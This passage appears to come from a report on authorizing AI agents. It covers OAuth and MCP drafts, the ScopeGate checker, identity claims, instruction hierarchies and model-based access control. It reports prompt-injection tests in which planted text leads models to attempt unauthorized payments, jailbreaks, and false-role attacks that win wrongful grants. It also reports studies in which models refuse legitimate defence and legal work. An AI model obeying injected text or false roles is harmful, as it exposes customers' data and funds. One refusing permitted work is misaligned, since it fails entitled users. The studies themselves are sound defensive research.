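The usual way to build this is OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar without revealing their password. The user logs in at an authorization server and approves the request, and the server issues the agent an access token. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that one field of the token identify the agent and another, called "sub", identify the user. Any service that receives the token must use both fields to decide whether to allow access. They also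 reject static API keys, the long-lived passwords that many programs use, for identifying agents.

OAuth token exchange extends the scheme to longer chains. Suppose the shop's tool server has to ask a courier's system where Helen's parcel is. The tool server sends the token it received to an authorization server and gets back a new one meant for the courier. If it forwarded the original token, every system along the chain would hold a credential that could be stolen or reused. For calls among the small programs that make up a single service, Kasselman and colleagues recommend an even narrower token that works only for one transaction with fixed details. A thief could not use such a token to raise the amount of a payment.

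Many agents ask the user to confirm a sensitive action. The draft does not accept a click in the agent's own window as authorization, because nothing outside the agent confirms it. The authorization server has to obtain the approval itself, for example through a notification on the user's phone.

The third revision of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues dates from July 2026, and by September an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with a document under a new name. Its authors work for OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and several companies that sell identity or security products, so the draft also shows what large suppliers are prepared to build. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, applies the same framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer.

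Many developers will meet these ideas through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The latest rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from July 28. If an agent contacts a protected server without a token, the server refuses and points it to the right authorization server. When the agent requests a token, it must name the server it wants to use. That server must reject tokens issued for any other server, and it must not pass the agent's token on. If the agent attempts something the token does not cover, the server should refuse and name the missing permission, which the agent can then request.

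Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that the July revision applies established OAuth practice and introduces no fundamentally new ideas. This is a strength, since companies already run the necessary servers. But authorization remains optional in MCP, and tools that run on the user's own computer are supposed to take their credentials from the surrounding system instead.

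Following the MCP rules would not by itself protect order 4417. OAuth permissions, called scopes, usually describe a kind of access, such as reading orders. Tom could hold a valid token with that scope, and the server would still need the shop's rule to determine that order 4417 is not his. Dissanayaka (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the user consents once, and the agent may then act hundreds of times in ways she never pictured. OAuth can establish that her grant is valid, but not that the agent should have attempted the action.

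In 2025, South and colleagues proposed adding two credentials to the user's ordinary login credentials, one for the agent and one recording what the user had delegated to it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes frameworks for authenticated delegation as still early research, not widely tested infrastructure.

None of these standards specifies how to turn a goal in ordinary language into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this translation to happen before the agent requests access, but their draft doesn't give a method. If a model does the translation, text that an attacker controls could widen the permissions before any check takes place.

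### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers usually build agents with frameworks, which are packages of ready-made code that pass messages to a model and run the tools it calls. If a framework checked by default that each call was authorized, many businesses would get a check outside the model without having to think about it.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a June 2026 paper by David Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher in Chile, examines three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of their public code to see whether anything checked a tool call's actual values against a policy before the call took effect. The audit counted only deterministic checks that refused the call if anything went wrong.

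All three let a developer choose which tools the model can use, but none had such a check by default. LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and passes it whatever values the model supplied. Developers can add a human approval step to these frameworks. The Stripe toolkit also limits the model to a fixed list of actions and to what the business's access key allows. Within those limits, it forwards the model's choice of customer, amount and payment. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may check more.

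This omission is not a bug in the usual sense, and the audit does not report it as a vulnerability. The frameworks leave authorization to the developer. The danger is that a developer may mistake the combination of a list of permitted tools and a check on the arguments for access control, even though a correctly formed argument can still name the wrong person's account.

Mellafe Zuvic proposes a fix called ScopeGate, a small program between the model and its tools. It contains no language model and applies five tests in order.

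1. The operator's policy must list the tool.
2. Each restricted argument, such as the account that receives a payment, must be one of the values the operator has approved.
3. An amount of money must be a real number between zero and a fixed ceiling.
4. A call that needs protection against accidental repetition must come with a trusted key that identifies it.
5. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error.

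Mellafe Zuvic argues that the policy must never come from a model, even during preparation, because letting the model write or expand its own permissions would be circular. Planted text that corrupts the tool call could also corrupt the rule that checks it.

The main demonstration used a fixed tool call, standing in for the output of a compromised model, that would have redirected a merchant's payments to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on the approved list. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. In another test, a language model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused all of them.

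The prepared attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version of the outside check, which accepted an amount with the special value "not a number". A comparison never finds that value greater than the ceiling, so a simple test for excessive amounts did not catch it. An outside check has bugs like any other software, but a repair to it lasts.

The evidence that ScopeGate doesn't block legitimate work is weaker. It refused none of ten harmless calls, but that result is statistically compatible with a true refusal rate of about a quarter.

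A companion test of 27 models indicates how often such a check might be needed. When planted text presented an unauthorized action as part of the user's task, the cheaper models a business might choose for heavy traffic attempted it in 60% of trials on average. The most capable models averaged 19%, and one of them, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. The figures come from one researcher's own test set and count attempts in a sandbox, where no call could do harm. Newer models may well do better, but a shop using ScopeGate would not need to know their failure rate to be sure that payments go only to approved accounts.

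A shop using ScopeGate would still have to protect order 4417 in another way. ScopeGate's published procedure compares values with the operator's list and ignores who is asking, so in the notation above its decision depends on a, r and c but not s. That is enough when a business has one correct payout account, whoever is in the chat. In a shop, the list would have to include Helen's order so that she could see it, and Tom's request for the same order would then pass. The shop would have to build a separate list for each session from the customer number in the login, or add a check that the order's owner matches the subject of the token.

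## The view that models can learn to weigh claims of identity

The shop's rule works because somebody has recorded who owns each order. Most of what people ask a language model for has no owner, so no such rule applies. A nurse who asks for the highest safe dose of a painkiller doesn't need permission to know it, and a public chatbot has no register of nurses to check. The model still has to choose between a full answer and a guarded one, and her claim to be a nurse is part of the evidence. People who hold the second view want to train models to weigh that evidence as a good pharmacist would.

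### Why an unproved claim is still evidence

Most people who mention their job are telling the truth, because most have nothing to gain by lying. A model that ignored every unproved claim would have to give a nurse the same reply as a poisoner who asked the same question. Either the poisoner would learn too much or, more likely, the nurse would learn too little, even though nurses far outnumber poisoners.

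Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about the dose, and 10 of them want to hurt someone. Of the other 990, 200 mention that they are nurses. One of the 10 falsely says the same. Among the 201 people who call themselves nurses, only one means harm, or about 0.5%, compared with 1% of everyone who asked. The claim proves nothing about any one of them, but it has halved the risk. The general rule is:

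odds of good intent after the claim = odds before × P(claim | good intent) / P(claim | bad intent)

Here the odds that a person asking is well-meaning start at 99 to 1. A well-meaning person is about twice as likely as an ill-meaning one to claim to be a nurse, so among people who make that claim the odds rise to about 200 to 1. If a full answer gives each well-meaning person a benefit B and lets each ill-meaning one do harm H, answering the self-described nurses does more good than harm as long as H is less than about 200 times B.

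The result changes once liars learn that the claim works. If all 10 of the ill-meaning people say they are nurses, the odds that someone making the claim means well fall to 20 to 1, which is worse than for people who say nothing about their job. A model therefore cannot learn a fixed weight for "I am a nurse", because the weight depends on who else makes the claim.

Supporters also appeal to responsibility. If a customer lies convincingly to a pharmacist, most people would put much of the blame on the customer and judge the pharmacist by what she had reason to believe. A model that acts sensibly on a false statement deserves similar treatment. But blaming the person who lied does not undo the harm, so this argument matters less as the possible harm grows.

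### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and why, takes much the same approach. Because Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to, the document suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little damage.

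What people say about themselves can make a model more or less willing to answer. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about maximum medication doses. Claude may say more when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but it should remember that people also pose as doctors to get around its limits.

Anthropic wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic. This fits the arithmetic above, since Claude trusts Anthropic more than anyone else, and a successful impostor would gain a great deal. Anthropic also wants Claude to examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be careful. There is little risk in believing a user who says she is fourteen, because a false claim only gets her a more cautious answer. The shop can likewise allow a suspicious chat to lead to more refusals but never to more permissions.

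OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Instructions still follow a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

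The revised Spec also has a new part on context, including how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what someone intends and prefers. This context is useful for deciding how to help, but it does not verify an old claim. If a user said in March that she was a nurse, a model that remembers this in October has no better proof that it is true.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Root-level instructions can come only from the Spec itself, and neither developers nor users can override them. The revision puts more emphasis on using these instructions to prevent the exposure of private personal information. To apply such a rule to Helen Marsh's address, the model must still know whether Helen or a stranger is asking, because showing Helen her own address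 exposes nothing.

Both documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz lists claims of authority, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its limits) and prompt injections among the questions that Anthropic's document leaves open.

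### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can train a model to treat text differently depending on where it arrived, though they cannot train it to know who is typing. They usually do this with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text, and train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. The ranking resembles the order of priority in OpenAI's message format, with the company that built the model first, then the business deploying it (OpenAI's "developer", Anthropic's "operator"), then the user. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave third-party text no authority of its own, so an instruction inside a web page counted only as information about the page.

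The method comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI. They created two kinds of training example.

1. In the first, the lower-ranked instruction fits the higher-ranked one. Wallace and colleagues took a request such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts, and placed the parts at different ranks. They then trained the model to give the answer that the whole request called for.
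2. In the second, the lower-ranked instruction conflicts with the higher-ranked one. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

The model needs both kinds, because with only the second it could learn to ignore users altogether. Wallace and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported that its defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which the training had not covered, improved by more than 30%. The model also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks.

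A newer OpenAI paper, *IH-Challenge* (Guo and colleagues, 2026), addresses that side effect. Its training tasks are easy apart from the conflict between instructions, and a short program grades them, so the model cannot earn a good score by refusing everything or by persuading another model that it did well. On 16 tests of the hierarchy, which include deliberate attacks, training raised the average score of a small GPT-5 model from 84.1% to 94.1%. That is a large gain on a problem some people regard as hopeless, but the model still fails about one time in 17.

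*Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, gives a further reason for preferring ranks to the model's own view of who deserves obedience. The company argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on what seemed good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. A chain of command leaves more of those choices to developers and users.

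An instruction hierarchy helps a model weigh claims of identity when they come from different sources. If a hospital states in the system prompt that everyone in the channel is a nurse, the model will give that statement more weight than a user's. It will give less weight to a document that calls the user an administrator. But the hierarchy cannot help the shop tell Helen from a stranger, because both write as users and the stranger's message contains a false claim rather than an improper instruction.

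### Social authority against formal rank

What a model learned before it was trained to rank its sources can also work against the hierarchy. *Control Illusion* (2025), by Geng and colleagues, tested this by giving six models pairs of conflicting formatting instructions, such as to write in two different languages, with one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message. A model that had learned the hierarchy would follow the system message every time.

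Even in these simple cases, the models often failed to follow the higher-ranked instruction. They tended to favour certain kinds of instruction regardless of rank. Geng and colleagues then replaced the formal ranks with social cues, attributing the competing instructions to sources that differed in authority, expertise or the number of people who agreed with them. These cues influenced the models more than the system and user roles did. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to defer to such sources from ordinary human writing, and that later training had not removed this habit.

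A model that weighs claims of identity should treat a title typed in the chat as weak evidence and the slot through which text arrived as strong evidence. Geng and colleagues found nearly the reverse, which is a problem for anyone who wants models to weigh such claims. However, their models are now old, and choosing between two languages is very different from handing over a customer's record. The improvement in *IH-Challenge* also suggests that training can considerably strengthen the effect of formal rank. Whether a false identity gets current models to grant access needs to be tested separately.

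### Advice and records

The case for weighing claims of identity is much stronger for some decisions than for others. Giving a fuller answer about painkillers to someone who says "I am a nurse" is a judgment about likely benefit and harm, while opening a named patient's record on the basis of the same claim is an access decision.

| | A fuller answer about doses | A named patient's record |
|---|---|---|
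| What the model must judge | Whether the answer will probably do more good than harm | Whether this person may see this record |
| What a true claim establishes | That the answer is probably useful | Very little, since most nurses do not treat this patient |
| Who bears the cost of a false claim | Whoever the liar harms with the answer | The patient, even if the liar does nothing further |
| Where else a liar could get it | Usually a reference book or a website | Often nowhere |
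| Whether a better check exists | Rarely, on a public chatbot | Usually, through the hospital's login |

Even if a model could detect every lie, confirming a person's profession would not establish that they have permission to see a record. A real nurse on another ward may have no right to open a patient's record, and the model would then be wrong to show it to her. The hospital has to check its staffing system to know whether she is treating that patient, because her message can't establish that.

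The reasoning about a thousand senders also works less well for records. Nearly everyone who asks the shop for order 4417 and says they are Helen Marsh may be Helen. A model that believed them all would serve customers well on average, but each mistake would harm a customer who never agreed to that risk and could reasonably expect the shop to check. People who want a customer's address also choose whom to target, so the honesty of most callers does little to protect a customer whose ex-husband is determined to find her.

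Anthropic's account of when to prefer rules supports this distinction. Anthropic generally favours judgment, but it thinks firm rules make most sense when errors would have very serious consequences, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would "create exploitable incentives for manipulation". A request for a patient's record plausibly meets all of these conditions, while a question about doses usually meets none of them strongly.

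Supporters of the second view can accept most of this and still point out that some customers have no session. If the shop answers these customers at all, a person or a system must weigh what they say. The shop can limit the harm a false claim could do, for example by letting the assistant tell a guest that her parcel will arrive on Tuesday without revealing the address. Part of the access decision then again becomes a judgment about harm, and a plausible but unproved claim may be enough.

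### When stating authority makes a refusal more likely

A model that weighed claims of identity well would help an honest professional somewhat more after she explained who she was. Two studies from 2026 found that models helped less after such explanations.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students had sent these requests to three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Every request was legitimate, because the students' job was to defend those systems. The models still refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes evasive answers and answers too general to be useful. The rate was 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama.

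The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were on the defending team or taking part in an authorized competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Among requests containing a word associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", the models refused 50.0% of those with a statement of authorization and 28.7% of those without one.

This comparison is weak evidence of cause, because students may have mentioned authorization mainly when they were asking for something that looked suspicious. Campbell and colleagues therefore reworded those requests to leave out the authorization. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% on the same tasks, which suggests that the statement itself caused some of the refusals. However, the reported rates imply that only about 6% of all requests contained such a statement, so the 21.8% represents only around 30 refusals.

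Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. A justification may alert the model that a request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people trying to get around its limits often claim to be security researchers. The second is what one would expect from the arithmetic when liars adopt a phrase that honest people use. A suspicious model is then reasoning sensibly about the average person who uses the phrase, but it is wrong about the student it is talking to.

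Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, ran a better-controlled experiment. They tested small versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and Apertus, each with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which a court or law firm can run on its own computers to keep case files private. They gave every model the same 1,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, 200 from each of five categories such as violence and illegal activity. They presented each request in four ways: with no introduction, with the user described as a defence lawyer, with the user described as legal counsel at a national supreme court, and with a standard jailbreak.

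Both legal introductions significantly increased refusals in Llama, Gemma and Apertus, by 2 to 20 times according to the study. The supreme court introduction had a larger effect on average than the defence lawyer one. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite legal introduction than after the jailbreak. Without an introduction, Qwen refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests, and neither legal claim changed that significantly.

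Kucherenko and colleagues then tested the models on real text, asking them to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. They ran the test in three languages, with and without the claim to work for a supreme court. The claim affected refusal rates differently in English and French.

| Model | English, no claim | English, with claim | French, no claim | French, with claim |
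|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 69.0% | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same claim about the same user nearly quadrupled Llama's refusals in English but only raised them from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Apertus reacted most strongly in French. A sensible estimate of a lawyer's honesty would not depend on the language she writes in, so these models were reacting to the claim's wording rather than weighing the claim in any useful sense.

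Together with *Control Illusion*, these results show that an important-sounding source can make a model more willing to follow an instruction, while an honest professional's introduction can make it less willing to help. The studies measured different things in different models, and supporters of training can fairly reply that both faults are calibration failures that better examples could correct. Qwen's results show that the bias against professionals is not inevitable, but they don't show good judgment, because a model that hardly ever refuses can produce such results without weighing claims of identity.

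Neither study included users who lied about their identity. Every security request came from a real defender, and the legal requests were harmless whoever sent them. The studies therefore measured the harm that suspicion does to honest users but not how many attackers it stops, and a developer needs both figures to decide how much weight to give a claim of identity. Campbell and colleagues want models to infer a user's intent from more of the conversation. They also observe that authorization in real security work is explicit, auditable and tied to a role. A model cannot get that kind of authorization from a sentence in a chat.

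### Verified accounts for the riskiest help

The developers have reached a similar conclusion about their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A Fable user can't get Mythos by telling the model that she works for a security company. Someone at Anthropic has to approve her organization, outside any conversation with the model.

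OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The programme lets individuals verify their identity to get fuller help with security work, and companies can request access for a whole team. OpenAI still prohibits uses such as stealing data or testing a system without its owner's permission. The programme deals with the problem that Campbell and colleagues found, since a defender with a verified account does not have to rely on a claim that attackers also make.

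By running these programmes, the companies accept that a request for help can become a request for access as models improve. Advice about finding software flaws is only text, and for years developers let their models decide how much of it to give. Once the advice became good enough to break into real systems, the companies began to treat it more like a record that only certain people may open. Their reasoning about senders also supports this restriction. If one liar in a million can do enough damage, a claim that anyone can type cannot make it likely enough that the sender is honest.

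Even with verification, the model still has a good deal to decide. Nearly all chatbot users have no verified account, so the model must judge their questions about medicines, locks and tax from what they choose to tell it. It must also judge requests from verified users, because an account can establish that a user works for a security company but not that the owner of the system she wants to test has agreed. Someone may also have stolen her password, and unusual requests may be the only sign of the theft.

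## The view that a model can judge access once identity is verified elsewhere

An account can establish who is asking without settling whether that person may see the answer. Suppose the shop gives its employees an internal assistant that answers questions using contracts, complaint files and meeting notes. Nadia Bell, a warehouse supervisor, logs in, and her account confirms her role. The shop's written policy lets supervisors see whatever they need to plan deliveries, but nothing about a colleague's disciplinary record. She asks why so many parcels went out late in March. The best answer is in a meeting note that also mentions an investigation into one of the drivers.

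People who hold the third view would let the model decide what Nadia may learn from that note. The subject s comes from the session, so nothing she types can make the system treat her as the head of personnel. But the model's decision also depends on how she words her question, so it can change with the conversation. They accept this weakness because the model lets the shop apply a policy that nobody has managed to write as code.

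### Why fixed rules may fall short

A fixed rule needs something definite to compare, such as an order number or a file name. Nadia's question names no file, and the answer might come from twenty files. The shop could label every document with the roles that may read it, but the meeting note has one paragraph she needs and another she must not see. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, argue that such labels take a lot of work to keep up to date and are still imperfect. They also point out that a model can answer from what it learned in training, and then a rule has no document label to check.

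Zisad and Hasan (2026) add in *LLMAC* that the work of writing, debugging and updating rules grows quickly with the size of an organization. A model could instead learn the policy from examples and explain each decision in a sentence that an auditor can read.

Context also matters. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, went through an airline's policy for customer service and found that 29 of its 43 requirements depended on the conversation or on earlier tool results. One such requirement is that the customer must agree to a booking after seeing its full details. The tool call that makes the booking looks the same whether she agreed or not, so a check that sees only the call must be wrong in one of the two cases. (The airline could record her agreement with a button outside the chat, but it would need something similar for each requirement of this kind.)

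Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) make the general case for this view in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, writing that the relevant context "cannot be exhaustively enumerated". They collected 14,682 decisions by smartphone users about whether an app should have access to resources such as the camera or contacts. Models agreed with the majority of users in up to 86% of cases. When users disagreed with a model and then saw its reasons, they preferred its choice 49% of the time.

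That is encouraging for phone permissions, but it applies poorly to Nadia's case. The phone users were deciding about their own data, and Groschupp and colleagues assumed that no app would try to manipulate the model. In a case like Nadia's, the model judges text written by an employee who may want a file she should not have.

### How the systems work

Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, give the idea a formal definition. An ordinary model produces an answer y with a probability that depends on the request x. In a role-aware model the probability also depends on the role r:

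P(y | x, r) = the usual distribution over answers, if x is in A(r)

P(refusal | x, r) = 1, if x is not in A(r)

The access set A(r) contains every request that role r may make, including those of all the roles below it, so a warehouse manager may ask everything Nadia may ask. This definition describes a perfect model, which training only approximates. Almheiri and colleagues trained models on requests paired with permitted and forbidden roles. Some models answered only yes or no, while others wrote the answer or a refusal. In both cases, the software put the role before the user's question. Users could not edit the role, but they could imitate it in their own text.

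Zisad and Hasan built LLMAC, a separate decision model, by training Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. LLMAC receives the user, the action, the resource and facts such as who wrote a document, and returns "allow" or "deny" with an explanation.

ARBITER needs no new training to make role decisions. The operator describes each role in a paragraph, and the system uses these descriptions at several points.

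1. An input filter asks a model which roles could reasonably put this question and whether the user's role is among them.
2. The system searches the document collection, adding the role to the search.
3. The model writes an answer from the documents and its own knowledge.
4. A fact-checker blocks statements that the documents do not support.
5. An output filter asks the model whether this role may see the finished answer.

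The operator changes what a role may see by editing that role's paragraph. The output filter is the part that would matter most for Nadia, whose question is innocent but could expose the driver if answered carelessly.

### Accuracy on database questions

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested whether models respect a role when they are told it truthfully. They used Spider and BIRD, two collections of databases with plain English questions that a model normally has to turn into SQL, a language for querying databases. The researchers added four roles to every database. The first could read everything, the second only some of the tables, and the third all the tables but only certain columns, as when a company hides salaries from most staff. The fourth could see very little.

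The model had to write the query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise. A policy engine worked out the correct decision by comparing the tables and columns that each question needed with those the role could read. Klisura and colleagues compared three designs:

- In the prompting design, one model received the question and the policy, and both decided and wrote the query.
- In the two-step design, one model wrote the query without seeing the policy, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the query against it.
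- In the fine-tuning design, they trained a model on Spider questions with the correct decisions.

They scored refusals in two ways. Recall is the share of forbidden requests that the system refused, and precision is the share of its refusals that were correct. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect system scores 1. These are the F1 scores without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Spider, prompting | Spider, two-step | Spider, fine-tuned | BIRD, prompting | BIRD, two-step | BIRD, fine-tuned |
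|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | not tested | 0.701 | 0.852 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | not tested | 0.757 | 0.851 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.878 | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.646 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.663 |

Fine-tuning gave the best score on Spider, but much of the benefit disappeared on BIRD, whose databases the models had not trained on. A company that fine-tuned a model on its current rules might see the same drop after reorganizing its data.

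The separate check helped every model on both collections, but much of the improvement came from using GPT-4o-mini as the checker. When Mistral 7B did the checking instead, it still caught nearly all forbidden queries on Spider, though about half of its refusals were wrong.

Longer policies made the decisions worse. The two-step design scored 0.90 on BIRD policies averaging 2,700 characters and 0.69 on those averaging 22,700. Large organizations, which have the most trouble maintaining fixed rules, also tend to have the longest policies. Smaller models also sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query.

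The policy engine could decide every request exactly, so the study does not really test the case for using a model. Klisura and colleagues chose databases because those exact decisions let them grade the models. They came closer to the ambiguity of a workplace in a smaller test, where GPT-4o-mini had to fully grant, partly grant or reject requests under a set of organizational permissions. Its average F1 score on the easiest requests was 0.29, or 0.38 with a separate check. They conclude that a safe system probably has to combine a model's reasoning with structured enforcement.

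### Altered and false roles

Almheiri and colleagues invented two organizations with 20 roles each and tested how language models responded when a request did not fit the role. On one set of invented office requests, the most accurate model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to answer yes or no, which got 89.3% of decisions right. It refused only 2.0% of permitted requests but granted 25.2% of forbidden ones. Overall accuracy therefore obscures how often the model makes the error that matters most for security.

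The errors also depended heavily on what was wrong with the role. The model rejected 99.8% of requests from roles that did not exist in the organization. It rejected 74.8% of those from a real role without the necessary permission, the ordinary case of a curious colleague. When the researchers slightly altered the role's code, such as by adding a dot, it rejected only 31.5%. Software that looked up the code in a list would have rejected all of these altered codes, so the system should check the role before the model sees it.

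In another test, users with a low-level role claimed a higher one in their message or told the model to ignore the policy. A smaller Llama model resisted 70% of these attempts, and 87% after training on similar examples. Users can therefore still claim a false role after their identity has been verified elsewhere, and the model has to consistently use the role that the software supplied.

Zisad and Hasan tested LLMAC on a system for handing in, reviewing and grading homework. It made the right decision 98.5% of the time, while three conventional schemes managed between 14.5% and 58.5%. The comparison is weak evidence about fixed rules, because their program computed the correct answers from seven explicit policies and would itself have scored 100%. One policy is that nobody may grade homework until it has two reviews. A programmer could write that rule in a line, yet all three conventional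 schemes scored zero on grading. Zisad and Hasan left prompt injection and other attacks to future work.

Lorenzo and colleagues compared ARBITER with a working fixed filter. They found no public collection of company documents to test on, so they used 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where a wizard may cast some spells and a cleric others. The system should have blocked 261 of the 389 questions. ARBITER got 85% right with its best model, Qwen2.5-14B, and the fixed filter got 91% right. ARBITER's recall was 0.91, so it let through about two dozen forbidden questions, while the fixed filter let through about five.

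The fixed filter's remaining errors partly support the third view. In some cases the filter correctly withheld the document, but the model answered from its own knowledge, which a rule about documents cannot prevent. ARBITER's input and output filters also worked better together. Alone, the input filter caught 60% of forbidden questions and the output filter caught 87%. Still, Lorenzo and colleagues accept that the gap between ARBITER and the fixed filter may be too large where even a few disclosures are unacceptable.

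### Results from newer models

Newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested so far, and the most recent evidence is considerably better. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 workplace scenarios in ordinary language, each with four versions. The requested action, such as a refund, was the same in all four, and only the evidence of permission changed. The person had authority in two versions and lacked it in the other two, for example because it had expired or covered something else. A model that always approved or always refused would get half of them wrong. Three people with security experience decided the correct answers.

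Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model that reasons before it answers, and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss built for applying written policies each got all 160 test cases right. This is the best support yet for this view, because the policies were in prose and the decisions depended on details such as a handover between colleagues. However, access was forbidden in only 80 of the cases, and a perfect score on those is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 4%.

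Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 requests from public examples of formal access policies, with a policy engine supplying the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1%. It wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests, letting a user open a folder because he owned a document inside it. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model in the same family that answered without reasoning first, wrongly approved 261 of the 448. A business that switched to the cheaper model would notice nothing wrong in ordinary use, because that model also approved most of the permitted requests.

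A system can also look safe because it blocks requests that its model failed to judge. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller model for a detailed review in a set format, it gave no usable decision in about three-quarters of cases, and the system blocked all of them.

Training may help further. The method in *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) reduced models' accuracy on forbidden questions to nearly zero on five datasets, whereas models without this training almost never refused. Instructions alone are less effective. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) gave three models an explicit list of the tools they could use and then tried to persuade them to use others. The rate of forbidden calls ranged from 4.0% to 37.0% across the models, and a model's general capability did not reliably predict its compliance.

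### What an error rate means in 10,000 requests

Suppose the shop's staff make 10,000 requests a year and 1,000 of them are for things outside the person's role, mostly by accident. The expected number of wrongful grants is:

wrongful grants = all requests × share that are forbidden × share of forbidden requests that the model grants

The fine-tuned Mistral 7B in the database study had a recall of 0.929 on Spider, so it failed to refuse 7.1% of forbidden requests. At that rate, the shop should expect 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.071 = 71 wrongful grants. At the rate Jing and colleagues measured for Qwen3.5-27B on formal policies, one in 448, it should expect about two.

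Those figures apply to people who ask once and accept a refusal. If someone tries k times, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability e, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)^k.

| | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on forbidden requests | 7.1% | 0.22% |
| Wrongful grants expected in 10,000 requests | 71 | 2 |
| Chance of success within 10 attempts | 52% | 2% |
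| Chance of success within 100 attempts | 99.9% | 20% |

(The two models took different tests, so the columns are not a fair contest between them.)

Real attempts are not independent. The model may refuse the same question every time, so the formula overstates the risk from someone who just keeps repeating it, but it understates the risk from someone who learns from each refusal and changes the wording. An average rate also combines questions the model always gets right with a few it usually gets wrong, and a person who finds one of those few can reuse it and tell others.

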